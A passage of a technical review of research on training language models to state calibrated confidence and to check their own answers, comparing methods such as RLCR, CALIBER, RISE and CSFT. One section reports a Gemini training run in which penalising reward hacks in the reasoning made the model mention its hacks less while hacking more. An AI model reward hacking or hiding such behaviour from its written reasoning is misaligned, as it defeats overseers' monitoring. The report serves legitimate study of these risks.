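Removing the uncertainty analysis lowered mathematics accuracy to 70.9%. The analysis comes after the answer, and the model is told not to revise the answer, so the analysis can't have corrected answers directly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* suggests that learning to reason about confidence improves the answers themselves, which would happen because the same weights produce both. However, raising the coefficient of the calibration loss from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered accuracy about as much, to 70.8%. Because accuracy is so sensitive to the settings, a single run can't establish that the analysis made the difference.

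In another comparison, the researchers kept calibration from affecting the reasoning by training a model on correctness alone and attaching a separate predictor of whether each answer was right. On mathematics, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.93 for CREDO and 0.84 for RLCR with the same seed. A trained predictor can separate right answers from wrong ones very well even when calibration doesn't affect how the model reasons.

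### Confidence before reasoning, after it or both

A model writes from left to right, so each token can depend only on the text before it. If the model states its confidence after the answer, it can base the number on its reasoning and answer, but the number comes too late to change them. A number stated first can be based only on the question, but it can affect the reasoning that follows. For example, a model that has just written 30% might work more carefully.

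In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence at both points. The target for the first number is the fraction of the model's attempts at the question that are correct, and the target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question in six of eight attempts, the first target is 0.75 for all eight responses.

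CALIBER adds the two calibration rewards to the rewards for correctness and format, and trains the whole response on the sum. The reward for the second number gives the reasoning direct credit, much as RLCR does. The reward for the first number gives the reasoning almost no credit on average, because the reasoning comes too late to change that number and a single answer has little effect on the group's accuracy.

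Using the group target for the first number largely prevents the calibration reward from encouraging reasoning that leads to wrong answers. If the target were instead the correctness of that particular answer, a model that had written 30% would lose 0.49 by going on to answer correctly and only 0.09 by answering wrongly. The correctness reward would still outweigh this difference.

The change from the first confidence number to the second measures how much the reasoning reveals about whether the answer is right. In the earlier example, where a confidence of 60% becomes either 90% or 30%, average confidence rises by 15 percentage points on right answers, to 75%, and falls by 22.5 points on wrong ones, to 37.5%. If the reasoning revealed nothing, a calibrated model would state 60% whether the answer was right or wrong. A large change doesn't necessarily mean the model checked its answer, because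 a first attempt can also reveal how hard a problem is.

On a mathematics test, CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence number. Its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. CALIBER's two confidence numbers were hard to train together from the start, so Finlay and colleagues began by training only the first.

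### How GRPO can cause overconfidence

GRPO normally divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this step can make a model overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model gives two forecasts, 70% and 80%. With the Brier score as the penalty, the 80% forecast has an advantage of +0.025 if the event happens and −0.075 if it doesn't. On average this is 0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005, so training correctly favours 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores turns the advantages into +1 and −1, which removes the larger penalty for being wrong that normally discourages overconfidence. The average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training now favours 80%.

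Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data with 20 categories of question, each with its own chance that the answer was yes. They used the logarithmic score as the reward. ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. With the division, the model stated either 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. They did not train a model with the Brier score, but the advantages they calculated for it have the same bias.

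In these experiments, all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Responses to the same maths problem can have different answers, some right and some wrong, so the bias may be weaker there. It is most likely to carry over to maths when a model gives the same answer every time, because its responses are then all right or all wrong.

When the reward applies to the whole response, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences in the credit that the reasoning receives. If every answer in a group is right, half at 95% confidence and half at 99%, the RLCR advantages are about ±0.001 without the division and ±1 with it. With the division, training pushes the two sets of traces apart as strongly as if half the answers had been wrong. Damani et al. and Finlay et al. left the division out, while Ma et al. kept it for both of DCPO's rewards.

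### Confidence values that the model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model produces during training. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely state low confidence before this training, and they prove that this slows learning. The gradient for a confidence value is

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose the true chance of success is 30%, but a model gives 90% in 99% of its responses and 30% in the other 1%. The push towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model gave both values equally often. There is also a 92% chance that no response in a group of eight gives 30%, in which case training on that group can't reinforce that value.

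After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its confidence still varied little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also found that models trained with RLCR and DCPO used few distinct confidence values. With DCPO, half of all answers on code received the highest confidence value.

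Damani and colleagues got a different result with RLCR. Their main model used the full range of confidence on HotpotQA, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. The starting model may explain the difference, since they began with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been further trained as an assistant. When they started with Qwen3-8B instead, ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.23, compared with 0.03 for the main model, and AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.69. On other datasets, though, the Qwen3-8B model had the higher average AUROC, at 0.71 compared with 0.68.

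As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question, replace the stated confidence in each with a target like DCPO's, and select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones. This improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, while accuracy stayed about the same.

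Rare checks present the same problem as rare confidence values, but more examples of low confidence don't necessarily add examples of checking. If 1.5% of a model's responses contain a check, a group of eight responses has an 11% chance of including one, and a group of 32, the size Damani and colleagues used, has a 38% chance. When a group does include a response with a check, direct credit makes checking more common only if its reward is above the group's average.

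## Checking learned from rewards for correct answers or for verification

Rewarding a model only for correct answers already encourages checks that turn wrong answers into right ones. Many reasoning models therefore check their work without any calibration incentive, so the effect of such an incentive is the additional checking it produces.

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its precursor, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning on correct answers, without first imitating worked examples. During training, its traces grew longer and it stopped more often to reconsider a step, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning, including the one DeepSeek had started from. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that base models that already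 verify and backtrack gain more from reinforcement learning than those that don't. So the training seems to have strengthened an existing habit, and not always a useful one. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites later analyses in which most of these checks were "fake verification", with little effect on the final answer.

### What thinking models do more often

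Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, collecting 15,282 responses from 15 open models on six benchmarks, three with text only and three with images. Eight of the models were reasoning models, which the paper calls thinking models, and the other seven were mostly ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. GPT-4o read each response and marked which of nine behaviours it contained.

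For each behaviour, the researchers calculated "lift", which is accuracy when the behaviour is present minus accuracy when it is absent. To rule out differences in difficulty as an explanation, they also sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces of the same problem. The table shows four of the nine behaviours. Ranges are across benchmarks, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

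| Behaviour | Thinking models | Comparison models | Lift, text models | Same-question difference, Qwen3-4B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% (MATH-500) | 67.9% (MATH-500) | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Thinking models corrected themselves, tried alternatives and expressed doubt far more often than the comparison models. This is partly because their traces are longer, but for text models the gap remained among responses of similar length, except the shortest. Jang and colleagues found a 20% rate of self-verification after confidence training, which looks low beside these figures, but self-verification and self-correction are different behaviours and the two groups used different judges.

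Responses that expressed doubt were less accurate overall, but the difference disappeared among repeated answers by Qwen3-4B's thinking version to the same question. Models probably express more doubt on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. Difficulty may hide some of the benefit of self-correction for the same reason. Self-correction matters most after a mistake. Among responses with at least one detected failure, such as an invalid inference, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often.

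These are correlations, and a trace that is already close to the solution may be more likely both to contain a successful correction and to end in the right answer. The benefit also depends on the task. On MATH-500, thinking models reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses with a detected failure, compared with 17.8% for the comparison models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical argument, the thinking models did worse, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

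The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a correctness reward either, because the released models had been through several kinds of training. Nyandwi and colleagues examined OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. At that stage, the thinking version already corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the instruction-following version. At least in this model family, most of the self-correction could have come from imitating examples.

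### "Confidence calibration" as a label

Confidence calibration has by far the largest lift in the table, at +79.6, but this doesn't show that calibration makes models reason better, because the label doesn't measure calibration as researchers usually define it. GPT-4o marked it present when the certainty expressed in a trace matched the strength of the reasoning, and absent when the trace was clearly overconfident or underconfident. A trace can receive the label without stating a probability, and the label applies to a single response, whereas calibration is usually defined over many answers.

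GPT-4o also had the correct answer when it labelled the trace, which probably affected its judgment. Text-model responses with the label were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it. A calibrated model should often be wrong when it says it is unsure, so many wrong answers would have received the label if GPT-4o had consistently recognized appropriate doubt. In the Qwen3-4B traces, fewer than 2% of wrong answers did.

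The label still reflects more than whether the answer was right. Among text models, it appeared in 95.9% of responses with sound reasoning but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning led to a right answer. It most likely means something like "confident, with good reason". Because that describes successful reasoning, the label's strong association with success is not surprising, and it is little evidence of what a reward for accurate confidence would do.

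In a small prompting experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues told the thinking version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step and add caveats even when fairly confident. The share of its MATH-500 responses containing doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On harder mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. This is some causal evidence that hedging inside the reasoning trace can lower accuracy, unlike a confidence score given after the answer, which comes too late to change it.

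A different prompt asked the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, use the right domain framework and attend to missing information. It raised MATH-500 accuracy to 90.6%. The calibration label became only slightly more common (62.0%, up from 58.6%), while use of appropriate domain knowledge rose by 8 points, so better-matched confidence is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

### Rewards for a correct verdict

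Developers can also reward verification directly. The model solves a problem, then gets its own solution back in a new prompt and judges whether it is correct. A program scores the verdict using the answer key. Because the verdict is a separate response, its reward doesn't apply directly to the reasoning in the original solution, and it can change how the model solves problems only through the weights that both tasks share.

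A reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one resembles a calibration reward, but it is coarser. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that approves it without checking earns 0.6 on average. If a check is equally likely to move that chance to 90% or 30%, the model can approve in the first case and reject in the second, earning ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8 on average. This gain of 0.20 is about twice the gain from the same check under RLCR. But a check that moves the chance from 75% to 90% or 60% doesn't raise the average reward, because approval is the best verdict either way. Under RLCR, that check would raise it by about 0.02.

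Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, use a reward of this kind in a method called RISE. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,523 mathematics problems. Each update combined ordinary solutions with a smaller batch of verification responses, in which the model critiqued and then scored its own solution. A verification response earned 1 if its score matched the program's, −0.5 if it didn't and −1 if the format was wrong.

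The models' verdicts improved far more than their solutions. Compared with otherwise identical training on correct answers alone, the share of correct verdicts rose from 26.8% to 74.5% for the smallest model, from 35.8% to 74.3% for the middle one and from 46.6% to 69.2% for the largest. Accuracy on the problems rose by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the improvement in verdicts may come from a change in which verdict the model gives by default. A model that fails most problems can score well as a verifier by rejecting every answer, just as it can lower its Brier score by always stating low confidence. The next table compares the 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts with giving the same verdict every time. The last column shows the score for always answering "right" or always answering "wrong", whichever would have done better on the RISE model's answers. Where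 "wrong" would have done better, the figure is an upper limit, because RISE gives badly formatted answers a different score.

| Benchmark | RISE answers correct | Correctness-only model's verdicts correct | RISE verdicts correct | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.8% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 74.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 41.6% | 65.9% | 63.3% |
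| Minerva Math | 34.6% | 37.3% | 48.6% | 65.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |

The correctness-only model's verdicts were only slightly better than approving every answer, which would have scored between 12.1% on AIME and 74.5% on MATH-500. With RISE, verdicts were clearly better than always approving or always rejecting on MATH-500 and AMC, but worse than always rejecting on Minerva and AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score improved most, but its average of 74.5% is about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

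Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary solutions more often contained a word such as "verify" or "recheck" after RISE, though the increase was slight in the smallest model. Among solutions with such a word, those from the RISE models were right more often than those from the correctness-only models, by 6.5 percentage points at 7 billion parameters.

One of their examples shows why phrases such as "Let's verify" are poor evidence of sound checking. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. The correctness-only model answered 222, wrote "Let's verify", confirmed that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3, and concluded that it is a multiple of 30. It never tested divisibility by 5. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3, which is enough to show that it is a multiple of 30. That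 answer was already right, so the example doesn't show the model using a check to correct a mistake.

Liu and colleagues also tried taking the verification examples from a finished model that had been rewarded only for correct answers, instead of from the model in training. Verdicts became much less accurate, but accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. If better solutions depended on better checking, problem-solving accuracy should have fallen too.

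Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, designed a reward that doesn't favour a fixed verdict. They found a plain 0/1 reward ineffective, because correct solutions soon dominated the training examples. In their version, the reward for a correct verdict depends on the other solutions to the same problem:

- approving a right solution earns 2 × the share of solutions that are wrong
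- rejecting a wrong solution earns 2 × the share of solutions that are right

An incorrect verdict gets a reward of 0. If six of eight solutions are right, approving a right one gets 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one gets 1.5. A model that approves everything averages 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and one that rejects everything averages 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Perfect verdicts average 0.75. To average more than 0.375, the model has to tell right solutions from wrong ones, which is close to what AUROC measures.

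Compared with training on problem-solving alone, this training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 43.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 52.9% to 56.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The second increase may be larger because a model with long traces has more room to use a better check before it answers. The 7-billion-parameter model judged 87.2% of its own MATH-500 solutions correctly, while approving all of them would have scored about 84%. The untrained base model scored 73.2%.

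### Training on verdicts alone

RISE and the method of Zhang and colleagues train models to solve and verify together, which makes the effects of the two kinds of training hard to separate. Chen and colleagues trained one set of Qwen2.5 models only to solve problems and another only to judge their own solutions. Each verification batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always gave the same verdict could not score above 50% in training.

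Training models to solve problems did little to improve their verification. When the models judged solutions written by a different model, training on solving changed their accuracy from 45.6% to 46.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 59.8% to 55.2% at 3 billion and from 64.5% to 68.8% at 7 billion. Training on verdicts raised it to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%, respectively. The advantage of training on verdicts over training on solving therefore shrank from 16.3 points in the smallest model to 0.7 in the largest.

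The effect in the other direction, from judging to solving, was stronger than one might expect. Models rewarded only for verdicts solved about as many problems as models rewarded only for solutions. From the smallest model to the largest, the rates were 21.7% against 20.2%, 29.5% against 28.5% and 38.4% against 38.9%. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a reward for judging answers can change how a model produces them. For the smallest model, though, training on solving was a weak baseline, because it raised the majority-vote score over 32 samples on MATH-500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%. The verdict-trained version scored 55.2%.

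The verdict-trained models also wrote less. At 7 billion parameters, they averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models avoid needless checks by checking only when they detect a likely error. A simpler explanation is that training on solving rewards long solutions when they succeed more often, while training on verdicts does not.

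Chen and colleagues also tested repair more directly. They took 1,545 problems with traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had GPT-4.1 turn the traces into partial solutions containing mistakes, and asked each model to continue. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained one, while training on solving helped only marginally. This is good evidence that verification training helps models recover from errors in a solution they are given. But the errors GPT-4.1 inserted may be easier for a model to notice than its own, because its own come from steps it found plausible.

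A model can also recover from a mistake without finding it, by solving the problem again from the beginning. *S²R* (2025) reports that existing models tend to check this way when prompted to verify an answer. The researchers preferred checks that test the answer without re-solving the problem, and collected examples by explicitly asking for them. A second solution can expose an arithmetic error, but a model that misread the question may do so again and get the same wrong answer.

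Combining training on solving with training on verification worked best when the two alternated in phases. When Chen and colleagues did this, average accuracy was 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% from the smallest model to the largest, higher than with solving alone at every size. Mixing both tasks into every update, as RISE does, gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, which for the largest model was worse than training on solving alone.

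### Repair after outside feedback

A model can learn to repair answers without learning to find its errors. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives a model several attempts at a problem. After each attempt, an external program checks whether the answer is right and reports the result to the model. The goal is to reach a right answer within the allowed number of attempts.

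Their method is called CAL-GRPO, for "calibrated attempt-level" GRPO. "Calibrated" refers to the weight each attempt gets in the update; the model states no confidence. With two attempts, a success on the first matters less if the model would probably have succeeded on the second anyway. The weight on the first attempt is therefore 1 minus the estimated success rate of second attempts. If 40% of second attempts succeed, the first attempt gets a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 1. Equal weights would overemphasize the first attempt and bias training away from the stated goal.

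On the MATH dataset with two attempts, CAL-GRPO had the highest overall success rate of the three methods that Ildiz and colleagues compared, mostly because the model corrected more of its failed first attempts. Training with equal weights mainly improved the first attempts. CAL-GRPO therefore trains a model to fix wrong answers, but the external program does all the checking, so the model might still be unable to tell that its first answer was wrong without being told. Verdict training, by contrast, teaches a model to detect errors but never rewards fixing them.

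### Rewarding the words of a check

Nyandwi and colleagues recommend that developers reward the reasoning behaviours most closely associated with correct answers, including confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. A language model would presumably have to judge those behaviours from the written trace. This is risky because training can change what a model writes about its reasoning without changing the reasoning in the same way.

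Google had an accident of this kind in 2026, with a penalty instead of a reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while the share of the model's hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

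The hacking itself did not decline. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run. That run was small and not part of any production model, and even at its end the model mentioned most of its hacks.

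A reward for phrases such as "let me verify" could fail in the same way, making the phrases more common without making checks more effective. The 222 example shows that a model can write a convincing but useless check even when nobody rewards the wording. RISE and RLCR avoid part of this problem because they compare a verdict or a confidence number with the answer key, so a useless check gets no reward by itself. But they don't test whether the written check produced the verdict or the number.

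## Fine-tuning on confidence labels alone

The most direct evidence that a calibration incentive can produce checking comes from Jang and colleagues, who trained two small models on the confidence number alone. Their paper appeared in June 2025, and they presented it as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference.

The method, CSFT, labels each question with the model's own success rate. For each of about 750 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the researchers sampled ten solutions and counted how many were right. If six were right, the label was 60. Each training example contained the question, a solution, a prompt asking for the model's confidence in its answer, and the label. Only the label and the tags around it counted towards the training loss, so training could change the reasoning only through shared weights.

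All ten solutions to a question get the same label, so the label measures how hard the question is for the model. Suppose six solutions are right and four are wrong. If the model finds the mistake in a wrong solution and lowers its confidence to 10%, it has assessed that solution well but moved away from the label of 60%. Checking can help the model match the label only by revealing something about the question's difficulty. CSFT therefore gives a weaker incentive than RLCR to assess a particular answer, which makes the increase in checking more surprising.

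### More checks and longer responses

The larger model was Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 3 billion parameters, and the smaller was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The larger model's self-verification rate on GSM8K rose from under 1.5% to 20%, as judged by GPT-4.1. Typical signs of self-verification were phrases such as "recalculate" or "let me double-check". Jang and colleagues also tested both models on MATH-500 and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, without training them on either benchmark. The table shows each measure before and after CSFT.

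| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | LLaMA 3B | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 227 → 289 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 250 → 292 |
| MATH-500 | LLaMA 3B | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 417 → 559 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 1.5B | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 445 → 478 |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaMA 3B | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 211 → 293 |
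| ARC-Challenge | Qwen 1.5B | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 106 → 115 |

Accuracy and response length rose in all six comparisons, whereas RLCR on HotpotQA produced longer responses without better answers. But most of the accuracy gains are small. On GSM8K, LLaMA answered 35 more of the 1,319 questions correctly and Qwen 23 or 24 more. On MATH-500, Qwen answered seven more correctly. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these small gains is due to chance. LLaMA's gain of 77 questions on MATH-500 is too large to be explained by chance.

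The calibration results are also weaker than the fall in ECE suggests. In four of the six comparisons, the trained model's Brier score was worse than if it had stated its average accuracy on every answer. On MATH-500, for example, LLaMA's Brier score was 0.31, but stating its average accuracy of 57% every time would have scored 0.25. LLaMA's confidence was clearly informative on GSM8K, where it scored 0.15 compared with 0.20 for a constant, and somewhat informative on ARC-Challenge.

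The extra length came mostly from low-confidence responses. In the lowest-confidence group on GSM8K, responses were on average nearly five times as long as the untrained model's. Some high-confidence responses became shorter. When asked how much money Jack has if he starts with $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100, both versions of LLaMA answered $120 with 100% confidence, but the trained one used 92 tokens and the untrained one 145.

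Jang and colleagues interpret this pattern as the model spending more effort where it is unsure. They report that nearly all corrected answers contained an explicit check, and they show a low-confidence example in which the trained model checks its work and answers correctly where the untrained model fails. However, they do not count how often a check changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. They also found redundant loops in some low-confidence responses. These loops also raise the average length, and a judge looking for phrases like "let me double-check" could count them as self-verification.

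### Training on random labels

To test whether the labels mattered, the researchers trained another copy of LLaMA with random confidence labels. Compared with the copy trained on true labels, its accuracy on GSM8K was 2.14 percentage points lower, its responses were 49 tokens shorter and its ECE was 0.05 higher. The following comparison combines those differences with the main results.

| LLaMA 3B on GSM8K | Untrained | Random labels | True labels |
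|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 69.2% | 71.3% |
| Mean tokens | 227 | 239 | 289 |
| ECE | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

About 49 of the 62 added tokens therefore depended on true labels, as did about four fifths of the accuracy gain. This is the best evidence in the paper that learning accurate confidence, rather than fine-tuning in general, changed the reasoning. The difference in length is stronger evidence than the difference in accuracy, which is only 28 questions.

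The pattern was different for ECE, where random labels produced about two thirds of the improvement even though they carried no information about which questions were hard. The model could have achieved this just by lowering its confidence from 100%. At 69.2% accuracy, a model that states 80% confidence on every answer has an ECE of 0.11, the same as the random-label model.

So most of the improvement in ECE could have come from hedging, while most of the extra length required labels that matched the questions. The random-label model's AUROC and self-verification rate are missing. The AUROC would show whether its confidence was as uninformative as it should be, and the self-verification rate would show whether checking, and not just length, depended on true labels.

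### Confidence before and after the reasoning

If the model bases its confidence on the results of its checks, the confidence it states after reasoning should be more informative than the confidence it states before. Jang and colleagues asked the trained LLaMA model for its confidence before and after its reasoning, and plotted accuracy against stated confidence for each. The two curves were broadly similar. They conclude that the model relies mainly on an internal sense of uncertainty and does not need to see its written reasoning.

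That result is consistent with how the labels work, since a model can predict them from the question alone. It also suggests that the checks contribute little to the confidence number. But the curves measure calibration, which can be perfect at both points even if the later numbers are much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Comparing the AUROC at the two points would have been a better test.

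The researchers also varied a KL penalty, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They applied it to the reasoning and answer tokens. The main results used no penalty, and accuracy and calibration were both better than in the original model, so letting the reasoning change did no visible harm.

When the request for confidence came before the reasoning, accuracy was instead lower than the untrained model's, and it fell sharply when the penalty was removed. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to express uncertainty at the expense of solving the problem. The template they print for this version still puts the number after the answer, so the only change may have been that the model was told earlier that it would have to give one. In either case, training on confidence can also make reasoning worse.

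A strong KL penalty could help show whether the extra checking caused the accuracy gain. If so, keeping the reasoning close to the original should remove both the checks and the gain, while calibration could still improve. The paper plots accuracy and ECE for different penalties but doesn't report how often the model checked its work at each one.

### Hard questions produce longer traces anyway

After CSFT, the model states lower confidence on harder questions. If it already wrote more on hard questions, its low-confidence responses would be longer than average even if training had not changed its reasoning.

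Reasoning models show this relationship without any confidence training. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, OpenThinker2-32B, on 10,000 maths questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Correct traces became steadily longer as difficulty rose. Length also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of similar difficulty, so it reflects more than the rating. *U-Space* (2026) pools three models and finds that the median incorrect trace is between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark.

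LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, and Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor guide to correctness before reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that this holds for all tasks. On MATH-500, ranking answers from shortest to longest predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.88 for models without reasoning or with it switched off, and 0.87 for reasoning models. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to Devic and colleagues' use of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice tests, where length varies less. GSM8K and MATH-500 are closer to the tests where length worked well for both kinds of model.

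Other work suggests that length itself does not determine confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds that reasoning models tend to state higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter or less elaborate. But *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that changes in length did not consistently change confidence when researchers reworded the reasoning, sometimes making it much shorter. This pattern would be expected if difficulty affects both reasoning length and confidence.

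Difficulty can therefore explain much of the link between low confidence and length in the CSFT results, but not why responses to the same test questions were longer after training than before, or why random labels added so few tokens. Jang and colleagues compared the lowest-confidence group with the untrained model's average over all questions. To isolate the effect of training, they would have to compare trained and untrained responses to the same low-confidence questions.

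Counts of checking phrases need a similar comparison, since longer responses have more room for them. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in responses from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81, but correcting for length lowered this to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The rise in self-verification is probably too large to come from 62 extra tokens per response alone, but the paper that reports it does not compare responses of equal length.

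### The untrained model's low scores

Part of the accuracy gain may come from better formatting. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning and answer in separate tags, and grading began by looking for the answer in its tags. A model that solved a problem but broke the format could lose credit. If training made the model follow the format more reliably, measured accuracy would rise without any improvement in reasoning.

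The untrained LLaMA model scored lower in this experiment than elsewhere. Meta reported 77.7% on GSM8K and 78.6% on ARC-Challenge, as reprinted in NVIDIA's *Model Information*. Jang and colleagues measured 68.7% and 65.4%, and even their trained model reached 71.3% and 69.5%. The GSM8K scores are not strictly comparable because Meta put eight worked examples in the prompt, but its ARC-Challenge test used none.

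A weak baseline could account for about half of the large gain on MATH-500, but the other half is still unexplained. Jang and colleagues measured 41.2% before training and 56.6% afterwards. LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* lists 48.9% for the untrained model, which is halfway between those scores and close to Meta's 48.0% on the full MATH test. The simplest way to settle this would be to report how many responses followed the required format before and after training.

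The random-label control makes formatting a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B with confidence labels and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the model was trained with true labels, a program could read the answer in 470 of 498 responses. When it was trained on the same answers with shuffled labels, the program could read only 66. So whether the confidence labels are true can affect the format of responses, at least when training includes the answer tokens, as it did in this study.

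### The rethinking prompt

Jang and colleagues also tried using low confidence to trigger a second attempt. When LLaMA gave a low confidence score on a GSM8K question, they pointed out the score in a new prompt and told the model to "explore an alternative approach that is likely to raise your confidence".

| Stated confidence | Questions | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Net gain in right answers |
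|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 56 | 9 |
| 10% | 143 | 55 | 79 |
| 20% | 38 | 32 | 12 |
| 30% | 29 | 21 | 6 |

The net gain of 106 right answers equals 8 percentage points on the whole test, three times the gain from CSFT itself. But it came from a separate procedure in which an outside program decides when the model should try again, so it doesn't show that training taught the model to correct its answers unprompted.

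The size of the gains is also odd. Accuracy rose by 55 points on questions where the model had 10% confidence. If 10% confidence meant a 10% chance of solving the question, an ordinary second attempt would succeed about as rarely as the first. The new prompt may have led the model to a better method. Or the low confidence may have come from a problem with the first attempt, such as a redundant loop that never reached an answer, and any fresh attempt would have avoided it.

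A control in which the model answered the same questions again without the rethinking prompt would distinguish these explanations, but Jang and colleagues did not include one. Selection also favours the method, because most first answers in these groups should be wrong, which leaves few right answers that a second attempt could change to wrong ones.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with the same models and training. Cacioli used similar labels, based on ten samples per question, but trained the model on answers as well as confidence numbers and used short factual questions from TriviaQA. In his preregistered version, he kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the labels were therefore high, and the model learned to state high confidence on every question. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

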